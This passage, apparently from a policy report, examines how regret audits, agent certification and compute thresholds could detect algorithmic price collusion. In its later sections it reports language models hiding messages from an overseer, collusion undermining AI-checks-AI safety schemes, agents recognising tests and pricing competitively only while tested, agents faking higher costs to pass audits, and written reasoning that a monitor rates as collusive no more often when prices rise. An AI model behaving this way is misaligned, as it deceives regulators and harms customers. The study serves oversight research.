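The result of an audit also depends on which type of regret it measures. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that two sellers can both keep prices high while neither could have earned noticeably more with any single fixed price. Both sellers would pass an audit based on that weaker standard. The stricter standard, which requires no swap regret, limits profits much more. Bichler and colleagues note that when the cheaper seller serves everyone and prices move in fixed steps, two sellers who meet it can each earn at most the margin of a single step.

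### High prices that an audit would miss

As the table shows, the main weakness is that a seller that keeps its price too high can look like a competitive seller with higher costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that this can happen without deliberate deception. In their simulation, two memoryless Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55.

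At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have passed the seller. The paper suggests investigating what costs are reasonable in each market. That would make the audit more accurate, but also slower and easier to dispute in court.

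An audit can also miss high prices if a seller ignores information that would have led it to charge less. For example, a hotel may know that weekends are quiet but charge the same rate all week. If that rate is the best single price for the whole week, the hotel has no swap regret, although its weekend guests pay too much.

Auditing only some of the sellers isn't enough either. A no-regret learner can pass its audit while a rival that sets prices at random keeps the market expensive. Hartline and colleagues reply that this rival would fail its own audit, but that works only if the regulator audits every important seller.

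The audit also needs a lot of data. In the two-price market, a competitive seller might charge 4 but test 5 in a tenth of rounds, against a rival that always charges 4. With plausible costs of up to 1.2, a limit of 0.4 and 95 percent confidence, the formula for the margin of error implies that this seller needs over 100 million rounds to pass, which takes more than three years at one price per second. Hartline and his co-authors acknowledge that their method suits online markets with very frequent sales. A more efficient test might need less data.

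A seller that prices badly without colluding can also fail. They consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms are readily available. That argument is weaker for a small shop that rarely changes its prices than for a large online retailer.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that AI agents that reason step by step be tested before firms may use them for market decisions. It describes these agents as "predisposed to exhibit collusive behavior". Whether an agent has to be tested would depend on its type, although the test itself would measure its conduct.

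The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the standard logit duopoly. Sellers started near the competitive price of 1.47 and played 300 rounds, with 20 runs per condition. When told to maximise profit, they charged 1.67 on average and had a profit gain of 0.44. When also told not to collude, they charged 1.90 and their profit gain fell to 0.19, so the instruction hurt both customers and sellers.

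The researchers then altered the model's internal activity while it reasoned. This moved the profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78, but another language model that read the sellers' reasoning rated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. A seller's written reasoning may therefore reveal little about its pricing. Reasoning can still affect prices in models without such alterations, since Fish and colleagues changed GPT-4's prices by editing its notes.

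For these reasons, the proposal would base certification on prices and profits. An agent would have to price close to the competitive level, not just earn low profits, because prices that are far too high can also lead to low profits. It would be tested against copies of itself and against known collusive and competitive programs, and developers couldn't see the tests in advance. Changing the instructions or retraining the model would void the certificate.

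Bichler and his co-authors likewise argue that auditors should examine more than the model and its instructions, because prices also depended on which market data the model received. A certificate would therefore have to cover the whole pricing system.

Limiting the requirement to reasoning agents is harder to justify, because Lee's Claude sellers kept prices high with reasoning switched off, and Q-learners don't reason in words at all. Extending certification to programs that keep learning would create another problem. Trained Q-learners need time to coordinate with a new partner, so a program that later colludes could pass a short test against unfamiliar opponents.

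Developers could also change the learning rule. Sivachandran and Paleja subtract a penalty from a learner's reward if it acts differently after a rival defects than after the rival cooperates. They also nudge learners toward competitive play. The combined method greatly reduced collusion among Q-learners in price-setting and quantity-setting markets, and it also worked with deep Q-learning in the price-setting market.

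The penalty targets threats, so by itself it would do nothing about sellers that keep prices high by mistake. It could also discourage ordinary competition, because a seller that lowers its price after a rival's cut may simply be making its best reply.

### What capability thresholds can do

The best argument for compute thresholds is that lawmakers designed them for dangers other than collusion. A Q-learner that keeps prices high can't help anyone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For those harms, capability is a sensible warning sign, and developers can estimate training compute before they release a model. The AI Act also leaves competition law in force, so a model below the threshold isn't exempt from the rules on cartels.

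More capable agents may also coordinate in ways that simple learners can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which one language model hid a message in ordinary text so that another could read it without an overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 percent and Mixtral 8x7B 16 percent, while the much older GPT-2 showed no such ability. The researchers had asked the models to hide messages, so the experiment measures ability rather than tendency to conspire. But a seller with this ability could hide messages to a rival in a product description.

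The report also warns that collusion could defeat safety methods in which one AI system checks another, because these methods rely on the systems not cooperating. The harm could therefore go far beyond high prices.

Capable agents could also be harder to test. According to the certification proposal, an agent might recognise a test, price competitively while it lasts and raise prices later, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only during inspections. A regret audit avoids this problem because it uses data from real sales. But an agent that understood the audit could deliberately imitate a seller with higher costs, as the simulated Q-learners did by accident.

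Greater capability can also help regulators, because a more capable model may be better at avoiding collusion when its owner wants it to. Instructions not to collude backfired with the small DeepSeek model but worked better with GPT-5.4. However, a more capable model may also be better at hiding collusion when its owner doesn't mind it colluding. A capability threshold could therefore help regulators decide which agents to test for hidden communication or for the ability to recognise when they are being tested. To find high prices, regulators would still have to examine markets where the software is simple.
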